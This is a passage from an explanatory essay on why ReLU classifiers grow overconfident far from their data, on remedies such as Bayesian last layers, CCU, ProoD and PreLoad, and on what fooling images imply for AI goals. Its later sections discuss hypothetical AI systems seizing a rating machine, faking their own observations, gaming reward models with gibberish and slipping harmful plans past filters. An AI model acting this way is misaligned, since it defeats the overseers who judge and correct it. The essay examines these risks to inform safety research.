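Deep networks handle shifted digits better because they build features over many layers, so Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deep RBF networks and other models with squared terms. Every model whose squared terms were strong enough to resist adversarial changes had a high error rate on its training data. One likely reason is that the gradient almost disappears away from a stored point. With γ = 1, an RBF unit's output at a distance of 5 from its stored point is about 10⁻¹¹ and barely changes if the point moves, so the gradient provides almost no information about where to move it.

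### Averaging over uncertain weights

Bayesian methods keep the ReLU network but treat its weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes it is enough to do this in the last layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of values φ, and the last layer multiplies these by its weights. The method gives those weights a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how uncertain the weights are and how their uncertainties are related. Averaging the prediction over this distribution gives a confidence of approximately

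1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)), where z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

The numerator is the usual gap between two logits, and φᵀΣφ is the variance of that gap. Far from the data, doubling the input roughly doubles the gap and quadruples its variance. The square root in the denominator therefore also doubles, so z levels off.

Suppose that multiplying an input by δ gives a gap with mean 3δ and variance 4δ². As δ grows, z approaches 3/√(π/2), or 2.39, and confidence levels off at about 92% instead of approaching 100%. That is still high for an input with no data nearby, and higher than the 86.7% that the formula gives at δ = 1.

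Kristiadi and colleagues prove an upper limit on confidence that depends on the length of μ and the smallest variance in Σ. If the training data determine some combination of weights almost exactly, this variance is close to zero and the upper limit is close to 100%. The proof covers only two-class classifiers.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* traces the remaining problem to the finite number of ReLU units. Far enough out, no more units switch on, so the variance grows only with the square of the distance. The proposed remedy adds infinitely many ReLU units, spaced evenly outwards from the data, whose uncertain weights average zero. In one dimension, a unit that switches on at c has the value x − c beyond that point, and it adds variance in proportion to (x − c)². Adding this up for all the units between 0 and x gives

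∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

The variance now grows with the cube of the distance, while the average gap grows only in proportion to it. So z shrinks towards zero and confidence falls to 50%. A program can calculate the extra units' combined variance directly, so nobody has to build them.

The table adds a variance of 0.1δ³ to the example above.

| δ | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | With infinite units |
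|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 91.6% | 78.2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 91.6% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 91.6% | 53.8% |

With more than two classes, the method adds independent random noise to each logit. Far from the data, the noise is much larger than the gaps between the original logits, so every class is about equally likely to have the highest logit in each draw. Averaging over many draws gives uniform confidence across the classes. The proof covers any number of classes, but it relies on approximations, including treating the network's output as linear in its weights.

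### What the Bayesian methods cost

The last-layer method can be added to a network that is already trained. For CIFAR-10, Kristiadi and colleagues fitted it in 23 seconds, and it raised the time to label the test set from 1.2 seconds to 1.7. Two methods that treated every layer as uncertain took 100 and 151 seconds to label the same images.

A larger drawback is lower confidence on ordinary inputs. In a test with two easily confused MNIST digits, average confidence fell from 100% to 67.5% on noise scaled up 100-fold, but it also fell from 99.9% to 79.4% on real test digits. With two classes, the formula never changes which class gets the higher probability, so accuracy stays the same.

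The researchers also tested networks with ten or more classes, which their theorem does not cover. The table gives average confidence on uniform noise that was multiplied by 2,000. The last column is for the slower of the two methods that treated every layer as uncertain.

| Training images | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | All layers Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
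| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method worked well on the three colour datasets but had almost no effect on MNIST, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that all the Bayesian methods performed well on far-away inputs. In later tests on enlarged images, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* also found that the last-layer method left confidence on MNIST far above uniform. Adding the infinite units corrected this.

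An extended version of the method also adds such units to the hidden layers, because an unfamiliar picture may be numerically close to the data but have unusual internal values. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 38.9% of images from other sources, the last-layer version 29.8%, and the extended version 24.2%. For MNIST the figures were 28.2%, 24.8% and 3.6%, and for CIFAR-100 they were 72.2%, 69.5% and 63.0%. The researchers had tuned the extended version on noise images, and this tuning made its probabilities on ordinary images slightly less accurate.

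### Estimating how probable an input is

Another approach is to estimate p(x), the probability density of the input itself, and refuse to label improbable inputs. This idea dates to at least 1994. Nalisnick and colleagues cast doubt on it when their model, trained on CIFAR-10, gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and higher still to images of a single colour.

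The problem also occurred with images other than photographs. A model trained on pictures of clothing needed 2.96 bits per pixel value for new clothing pictures and only 1.83 for handwritten digits. Two other types of generative model gave similar results. Averaging five models did not help, and stopping training earlier would not have prevented the problem, because it was present throughout.

A bell curve shows why the narrower spread of the house-number data matters. Suppose a model fits a bell curve with variance 4 to its training data. New data with the same mean and a variance of 1 lie closer to the peak, so their average likelihood is higher, by about 0.54 bits per value. Widely spread data get lower likelihoods under a narrow curve because more of their values fall in its tails. Consistent with this, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.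 The researchers derived this explanation from a rough approximation for one kind of model, but it also accounts for the higher likelihood of greyer pictures.

A likelihood threshold could therefore accept a blank picture and reject a detailed photograph. Generative training does not guarantee resistance to adversarial examples either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model that misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones.

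### Density models with a guarantee

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, deliberately used a simpler density model whose behaviour far from the data they could control. They call the method Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It estimates one density for ordinary images, p(x | in), and another for images from elsewhere, p(x | out), and combines them with the classifier's usual probabilities, p(y | x, in):

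p(y | x) = [p(y | x, in) p(x | in) + (λ/K) p(x | out)] / [p(x | in) + λ p(x | out)]

The number λ reflects how common outside images are compared with ordinary ones, and the researchers set it to 1. The classifier's probabilities stay almost unchanged where the density for ordinary images is much larger than the density for outside images, and every class gets a probability close to 1/K where it is much smaller. Because the formula mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal ones, it never changes which class ranks first.

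Each density is a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps, and the bumps for outside images are at least twice as wide as those for ordinary images, so the outside-image density is much the larger of the two far from the data. Suppose there is one input number and one bump of each kind, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 for ordinary images and 2 for outside images. The ordinary-image density divided by the outside-image density is then 2 exp(−3x²/8). If the classifier itself is always certain and there are ten classes, the combined confidence is 70% at x = 0, 38% at x = 2 and 10.4% at x = 4. The confidence at x = 0 is only 70% because there is only one input number. With 20 input numbers, the factor of 2 becomes 2²⁰, about a million, and confidence at the centre is almost 100%.

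The main theorem gives a distance beyond which no class gets confidence above (1 + ε)/K. Another result limits confidence throughout a ball of inputs by comparing the highest density that ordinary images could have in the ball with the lowest density that outside images could have there. This result can rule out confident labels near a noise image without checking every variation of it.

Meinke and Hein drew 200 uniform noise images for each dataset and found the largest ball around each image in which their classifier's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times uniform confidence, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched inside these balls for inputs that other networks would label confidently. A search succeeded if the network's confidence on an input exceeded its median confidence on real images.

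| Training images | Successful searches: ordinary | Outlier exposure | ACET | CCU | Test error: ordinary | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| SVHN | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 0% | 23.3% | 25.9% |

The zeros for CCU were certain in advance because the researchers used its guarantee to choose the balls. The results for the other networks are more informative. Those networks nearly always failed there, except the ones trained with ACET, which did almost as well as CCU without a guarantee.

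The densities added little to the detection of photographs from other collections. A random CIFAR-10 picture got higher confidence than a random CIFAR-100 picture 94.2% of the time with CCU and 95.3% of the time with outlier exposure. Densities of this kind are too crude to separate one set of photographs from another, so detecting unfamiliar photographs depends mainly on training with outside images.

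Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, replaced the two densities with a small second network. This network, the discriminator, estimates the probability p(in | x) that an input is an ordinary one. Their method, ProoD, combines it with the classifier:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, in) p(in | x) + (1/K)(1 − p(in | x))

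The discriminator is also a ReLU network, so without some restriction it could label a far-away input as ordinary with near certainty. To prevent this, the researchers make all the weights in its last layer negative. The values entering that layer come from ReLU units, so they cannot be negative and can only lower the discriminator's score as they grow. Along almost any ray, at least one of them normally grows without limit. The score then falls without limit, p(in | x) tends to zero and confidence tends to 1/K.

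The one-input network from the ReLU proof illustrates this. Its gap is 4·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1), and its training examples lie between 0 and 1. Let the discriminator's score be 5 − ReLU(x − 1), with p(in | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−score)).

| x | Classifier alone | p(in given x) | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 99.9998% | 1.8% | 50.9% |

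The guarantee fails in any direction where none of the discriminator's last hidden units grows. In this example, this occurs left of zero, where p(in | x) stays at 99.3%. Meinke and colleagues found no such failure in the cases they checked.

They also trained the discriminator to resist small changes to outside images, and calculated limits on its output by passing the lowest and highest possible value of each pixel through it layer by layer. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for ordinary training. A random CIFAR-10 picture got higher confidence than a random house number 98.3% of the time. Changing each pixel of every house number by up to 0.01 could not reduce this figure below 53.3%. For a network trained with outlier exposure, changes found by a search within the same limit reduced the figure from 97.3% to zero.

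The guarantee was weaker for CIFAR-100, at 19.7%. For every method the researchers considered, including their own, the guaranteed limits on false positives at a fixed threshold were too loose to be useful. ProoD also needs a suitable collection of outside images for training.

### An extra class with squared features

An ordinary extra class has the same weakness as the other classes, because its logit also follows a straight line far from the data and may grow more slowly than theirs. Rashid and colleagues proposed a method called PreLoad, which makes the extra logit grow faster. If G₁(x), G₂(x) and so on are the values in the last hidden layer, an original class has the logit

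zₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ Gⱼ(x) + bₖ

and the extra class has

z(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ Gⱼ(x)² + b, with every vⱼ greater than zero

Along a ray, the hidden values of a ReLU network eventually become linear functions of the scaling factor. The original logits therefore grow at most in proportion to that factor, while the extra logit grows with its square. Because all the vⱼ are positive, the squared terms cannot cancel, and the extra class eventually gets almost all the probability.

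The extra class may overtake the original classes only at a large scaling factor. Suppose one hidden value equals the scaling factor δ, the highest original logit is 10δ and the extra logit is 0.1δ² − 5. At δ = 50, the original logit is still ahead, by 500 to 245. The extra logit doesn't overtake it until δ is just above 100. The theorem gives no distance by which this must happen.

Rashid and colleagues prove two results about PreLoad. For any network with finite weights in its last layer, PreLoad keeps confidence in an original class from tending to 1, although it could still level off at a high value. The stronger result, that the extra class gets the highest confidence, applies to ReLU networks and almost every input. It assumes that no two hidden values grow at the same rate along the ray. A large network would often violate this assumption, because several units are usually off and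 therefore share a growth rate of zero. But the proof needs only one hidden value that keeps growing.

Transformers usually apply layer normalisation just before the last layer, which prevents the extra logit from outgrowing the others in this way. The squares of normalised values always add up to the same number, so if the vⱼ were all equal and the normalisation had no learned rescaling, the extra logit would be the same for every input.

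The researchers trained PreLoad's extra class on 300,000 outside images. They compared it with an ordinary extra class, with outlier exposure, and with a method that fits Gaussian densities to the last hidden layer of a finished network. They set every threshold to accept 95% of ordinary test images. The far-away inputs were uniform noise multiplied by 10,000. The other columns show average results for six collections, four of photographs or other pictures and two of noise.

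| Method | Far-away inputs accepted, CIFAR-10 | Other images accepted, CIFAR-10 | Other images accepted, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Gaussian densities | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The 20% for the ordinary extra class is an average of five training runs. Its reported margin of error, also 20 points, would result if one run accepted every far-away input and the other four accepted none. Whether an ordinary extra class works far from the data may therefore depend on chance differences between training runs. The squared features removed this uncertainty.

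They made little difference on the other images, where PreLoad and the ordinary extra class had almost the same results. Both methods trained an extra class on outside images, which probably explains their low acceptance rates there. Performance on far-away inputs was a poor guide to performance on the other images. The Gaussian method was also perfect on far-away inputs, but for CIFAR-10 it accepted 38.0% of the other images, more than three times as many as outlier exposure, which failed completely on far-away inputs.

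### Fooling images within the pixel range

Fooling images have ordinary pixel values, so they are never as far away as most of these guarantees require. Two valid CIFAR-10 images can be at most 55 units apart, while uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 is about 320,000 units from a black image. Rashid and colleagues note that their far-away inputs lie outside the range of real images, so they tested realistic images separately.

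A simple range check is enough to satisfy a guarantee at infinity. Suppose a program gives every class 10% whenever a pixel value is outside the valid range, and otherwise returns an ordinary network's answer unchanged. It would give uniform confidence for every image whose pixel values were scaled up enough, and it would reject all the noise multiplied by 10,000, but it would label SPOOF's nearly black pictures exactly as confidently as the ordinary network does.

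Guarantees that give a specific distance can apply within the pixel range, but only in limited areas. CCU's guarantee covers neighbourhoods of uniform noise, and ProoD's covers small changes to particular images. A search for fooling images can start anywhere and change any number of pixels. An RBF network with a large enough γ would accept only close copies of its stored images, so it would also reject most new photographs.

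The Bayesian last layer, PreLoad and the Gaussian method calculate uncertainty from the last hidden layer alone. Like a retrained last layer, they therefore cannot distinguish a photograph from a metamer that produces the same activations in that layer.

Guarantees at large distances are more useful for inputs without natural limits, such as laboratory measurements or time, than for language models, whose inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary and cannot be scaled up. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the ReLU theorem to inputs in which only some of the numbers grow. It reports that, on synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observations given to the model.

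## What the evidence shows about learned concepts

A classifier without a conservative boundary may still sort ordinary photographs well. The boundary matters more when an AI system uses the classifier's score as a goal, because the system then looks for things that score highly instead of labelling whatever it receives. Yudkowsky and others have argued that the results could be bizarre. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

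1. Training fixes a classifier's labels only near the examples.
2. The region that gets a class's label extends far beyond them.
3. Most of that region is unlike the examples.
4. A system told to produce the highest-scoring instance of the class searches the whole region.
5. The instance it chooses is therefore likely to be atypical.

### Smiling faces, burritos and screwdrivers

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learn as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Its training examples might include smiles, frowns, cats and boats but no molecular smiley faces, so a rule that counted molecular smiley faces as smiles would still fit every label.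 The Arbital article on conservative concepts adds that the machine might make the faces so small because the same amount of matter yields many more tiny faces than smiling people.

The article's other example is an AI that sees five burritos and five other objects and has to make a new burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the five other objects contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude it. Adding a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example might not teach the AI to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A conservative rule would stay close to what the five good burritos have in common, including the absence of all these poisons, but it would still have to allow a new burrito that is not a molecular copy of them.

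*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If its concept is too simple, it may produce extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper to make. If the concept covers only the 10,000 examples, the system may report that it cannot make a screwdriver because it cannot copy any of them exactly.

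### What the labels leave open

Yudkowsky supports the first premise by counting concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept either includes or excludes each image, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. Exactly half of those left include any particular unlabelled image, so the labels alone give no information about whether that image belongs to the concept being learned.

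This proof applies just as much to the next ordinary photograph, yet a trained network usually labels that photograph correctly. Networks and their training must therefore favour some concepts over others, a tendency called inductive bias. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith makes a similar point against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that worrying about how many functions fit the data is too general, because it ignores how well machine learning often works on unfamiliar inputs.

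Separately trained networks often gave a fooling image the same label, so inductive bias seems to favour particular labels even far from the training examples, though people would rarely have chosen those labels. The two one-input networks that fit the same data but disagree at x = 10 show that training can also leave the label of a distant input undetermined. The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise, that fitting the examples does not guarantee sensible labels elsewhere.

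### How much of the region is strange

The ReLU network theorem proves that, under its conditions, these networks' confident regions extend to infinity in almost every direction. No one has proved that a network must give confident labels to noise with valid pixel values, and networks varied widely in their confidence on such noise. RBF networks can have small confident regions. Ordinary training therefore commonly produces large confident regions, but they are not a necessary feature of classifiers.

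It is harder to measure how much of a region is unlike the examples. The most direct evidence comes from Gupta and Adami's experiment. They estimate that false replicators would vastly outnumber real ones, but the estimate is rough and covers one artificial problem. Nobody can count the members of a class of photographs, but the example of a hyperplane through a cube shows how easily a simple boundary can enclose a huge volume that contains no examples. Applying either result to a concept such as "smile" or "safe burrito" is an extrapolation.

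### What a search would choose

Even if most of the region is strange, the highest-scoring instance could still be ordinary, depending on how many strange instances there are and how widely their scores vary. Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 ordinary instances, whose scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a billion strange ones, whose scores average 0, and that both sets of scores follow bell curves. If the strange instances' scores also have a standard deviation of 1, the best strange instance will score about 6 and the best ordinary one about 8. If the strange instances' standard deviation is 2, the best of them will score about 12.

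In experiments, classifiers often handle typical unnatural inputs well but fail on inputs found by a search. Reward models gave random tokens low scores, and Gupta and Adami's network rejected most random programs, but searches found inputs that fooled both.

A goal may also reward producing more instances or using fewer resources. If an AI's goal is to produce as many smiles as possible, each tiny face only has to score high enough to count, even if a human smile scores higher. The argument's conditions are easier to meet for such goals, because atypical instances only need to pass a threshold.

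Whether an AI system would search in this way depends on how people will build and train it. Researchers designed the searches in the classifier experiments, so the experiments show what a search can find but not whether a future AI would conduct one.

### Pixels and forced choices

A camera's output has a maximum, so an AI cannot bring about the enormous pixel values in the theorem, and the theorem is not direct evidence about goals defined by images. But fooling images do not depend on such values. For example, a screen could display SPOOF's nearly black pictures. The theorem may be more relevant to a goal based on a quantity with no natural maximum, such as money or the number of objects produced.

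Softmax forces a classifier to choose a class even when none fits, but similar errors occur in models without this constraint. A network with separate yes-or-no outputs still made errors on most of Goodfellow and colleagues' noise images. Gupta and Adami's experiment is a better test, because their network could label a program "not a replicator" and had learned from many random programs with that label. The search still succeeded. Reward models, which have no classes to choose between, also gave high scores to gibberish.

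### Images and their causes

Yudkowsky wants the conservative boundary to enclose the causes of what the AI observes, as represented in its model of the world, rather than images. The Arbital article points out that a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical, so no boundary around images could separate them. Experiments with image classifiers therefore bear on his proposal only by analogy. An AI with a good model of the world might know that a "baseball" is only a pattern on a screen and not count it as a baseball.

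If an AI learns a concept of causes from examples, the concept is a classifier whose inputs are descriptions of the world instead of pixels. It could therefore have the same problem with inputs far from those examples. The image experiments do not show how large that problem would be.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. A person first puts a real sandwich there, and the system records the resulting state of the world, G, as it represents it. A function φ reduces each state to a short list of numbers, and the system scores a state S by its closeness to G:

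U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

Like the response of a single RBF unit, this score is highest at the example and falls with distance, so an extreme sandwich doesn't score higher. But the score depends entirely on φ. The system could put a realistic photograph of a sandwich in front of its camera and a rock of the right weight on its scale. If φ gives this state the same numbers as G, much as an image network gives a metamer nearly the same internal values as a photograph, the state gets the highest possible score.

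Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing φ so that it helps to predict future observations. Such a φ would probably distinguish a real sandwich from a photograph of one, because moving the camera would reveal the difference. But the system could also connect itself to a virtual world that faked every later observation. They therefore suggest preventing φ from changing suddenly. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it could still leave and find no sandwich, so its state should be far from G. If φ cannot change suddenly, the next state should be far from G too. They consider the idea worth exploring but say it needs more work.

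### Penalising false positives

In the discussion of the Arbital article, one commenter suggested that a conservative concept might simply be one learned with a large penalty on false positives:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × regularisation

The last term favours simple rules, and λ sets its weight. Without that term, and with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best classifier would accept an input only if its chance of being genuine were above 100/101, or about 99%. This threshold makes the classifier stricter about inputs that resemble both kinds of example.

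But as in the number game, the penalty applies only where there are negative examples. If none of them is a poisoned burrito, a rule that accepts poisoned burritos has no false positives of this kind, so weighting such errors 100 times as heavily has no effect. A classifier may also assign more than 99% confidence to something strange, as many did to fooling images.

Weighting negative examples more heavily in cross-entropy training has a similar limit. A weight of 100 lowers the ideal gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" by ln 100, or about 4.6. Even if this reduction applied everywhere, a gap of 13 far from the data would fall only to 8.4, which still gives 99.98% confidence in "yes".

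Developers could use a search to find the missing negative examples. Taylor and colleagues object that people may struggle to label very strange cases correctly, and that a network trained on many of them will still mislabel others. Nguyen and colleagues' repeated retraining on MNIST supports the second point. Another commenter suggested that adversarial training might produce more conservative boundaries. It can do so near the examples used in training, but it does not directly constrain labels elsewhere.

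### Whether the AI has a judge

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether conservative concepts needed separate work. In a comment on the burrito example, Christiano (2016) distinguished two possible goals of conservatism. One is to make an AI extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as people intended, which he considered hopeless. The other is to prevent mistakes when developers already have a reliable test for burritos that they can run in practice.

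He argued that with such a test, the AI can learn caution by itself. If it gets a reward only when its product passes, and it can learn the concept "definitely a burrito", it will do best by making things that are definitely burritos. The developers need a good enough judge, but they don't have to define a conservative boundary.

Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal test that would detect every poison. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming that the AI could not seize the rating machine and that the machine's builders knew about every poison the AI might use.

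Christiano thought much depended on how capable the judge had to be. If developers check only 1% of the burritos, they can use 50 times as much computing power on each check as the AI uses to make a burrito, and this increases the total computing power by only half. That may be enough if the judge needs to be only modestly more capable than the AI. Christiano thought a modest advantage was probably all the judge needed, but he was not sure. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

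The classifier experiments mostly involve networks that no more capable judge is checking. A search for fooling images optimises a fixed network's score, and nobody corrects the network during the search. The gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers would fail if a competent person read it. The results are therefore a reason not to treat a learned score as the final test, but they provide little evidence about an AI that a more capable judge keeps checking.

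### Penalising volume

A more direct way to get a conservative boundary is to penalise a classifier for the amount of input space its classes occupy. Turner's 2018 post *Open-Category Classification* proposes this for a classifier that can also answer "unknown". In outline, the loss would be:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × complexity + g(V)

V is the share of all possible inputs that get a label other than "unknown". That share would usually be tiny, so the function g turns it into a number large enough to affect training. The complexity term is meant to stop the classifier from drawing a contorted boundary around each training example. A classifier might leave out one unusual cat to avoid covering a large empty area, but it would extend its boundary to include several cats like it. Unlike a penalty on false positives, the g(V) term can affect areas with no examples.

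V is hard to measure. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 images, so no program can check them all. Random sampling would reveal a class that fills half the space, but it would in practice never hit one that fills only 10⁻⁶⁰ of it. V is easier to measure for a decision tree, because it can be calculated from the tree's rules. If the tree's only input is a grey pixel with 256 possible values and it labels 64 of them "cat", that class fills a quarter of the space. A program could convert a neural network into a decision tree, but the tree might not match the network closely enough.

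Turner thought the most promising option was to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers and measure volume in that smaller space. A search would look for the outer surface of each class along many directions. This would work because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outer tenth of the radius contains 99.997% of the volume, so ignoring the middle causes little error. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a grid with ten points along each of 20 axes has 10²⁰ points.

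Compression could also hide the problem. Taylor and colleagues warn that the compressing network may have adversarial examples of its own, which are strange inputs that it represents like ordinary ones. The classifier would accept the strange inputs no matter how tight its boundary was in the compressed space.

Even if volume could be measured perfectly, a penalty on pixel volume might do little about some of the inputs that fool classifiers. Nearly all possible images look like static, so the penalty would mainly reward a classifier for rejecting static. Images that are black except for a few coloured spots make up a negligible share of the space. Rejecting all of them would hardly change V, although SPOOF found many that networks labelled with near certainty. Rejecting any other small set of dangerous exceptions within a class would also hardly change V.

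Turner suggested first testing the idea in a space small enough to check completely. Gupta and Adami's programs might be suitable, because researchers already have a complete list of the real replicators.

Even a successful conservative boundary could have dangerous cases inside it. The Arbital article warns that a powerful search might find them, and suggests having the AI report unusual steps in its plans for people to check. It also proposes conservative planning, in which an AI would, for example, buy ingredients and cook a burrito instead of building one with nanotechnology.

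### Better concepts and stronger searches

In response to the example of molecular smiley faces, Hibbard argued that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions more accurately than people do, and such pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky answered that telling smiley faces from human smiles is not the same as knowing which one people want. Someone sorting artworks might correctly count the *Mona Lisa* as smiling, even though it is only a painting. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of human facial expressions would be a bad goal, because an AI could satisfy it by forcing people's faces into permanent smiles.

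Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is more optimistic. When a neural network learns to generate faces, almost none of the faces have obvious deformities. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but such a network usually doesn't. Grace argues that an AI might learn human values about as well, and that small errors need not be catastrophic, since people's values differ too.

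Face generators show that networks can learn a complex concept in detail, but they produce typical faces without searching for the images a face detector scores highest. When Reznik and colleagues searched a generator's pictures, they found many to which classifiers confidently gave conflicting labels.

Carlsmith similarly distinguishes recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs from creating the most cat-like image possible. He expects the second task to require a much more accurate concept, because the image is optimised to fit that concept. In a December 2025 talk, he said that asking ChatGPT for such an image just produces a cat. His essay nevertheless leans towards testing a network by searching for the input it scores most highly, because the network may not be able to produce that input on request, just as people do not necessarily know what tastes best to them.

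In a more recent comment, which Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky also focuses on maximisation. He expects an AI's goals to be roughly right on the training data, but says that "their max outside the training distribution is way different" from what developers hoped. Carlsmith accepts that optimising slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard could produce a worthless future, but he doesn't think developers have to build an AI that does this. They could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as lying or resisting shutdown.

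Such an AI would use its concept of honesty to reject dishonest actions, not to find the most honest one. Carlsmith argues that a slightly different concept, which he calls "schmonesty", might then be good enough, just as an image classifier can be useful despite its adversarial examples. He also points out that today's AI systems often behave well in unfamiliar situations, and that people who treat the systems' failures as evidence should count the successes too.

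This reduces the pressure on the concept but may not remove it. If a filter wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a million and an AI considers a billion harmful plans, about 1,000 will pass. The AI may then choose one of these if it serves the goal better than any harmless plan. Carlsmith discusses this problem as "nearest unblocked neighbor". He is unsure how hard it is to block enough of the harmful options, and he recommends limiting what an AI can do as well as shaping its motivations.

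Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to test an AI thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it more freedom. He proposes training systems on one set of choices and testing them on another. Fooling images are a reason to include an automated search for failures in such tests, since classifiers that did well on new samples often failed when a program searched for inputs they would get wrong.
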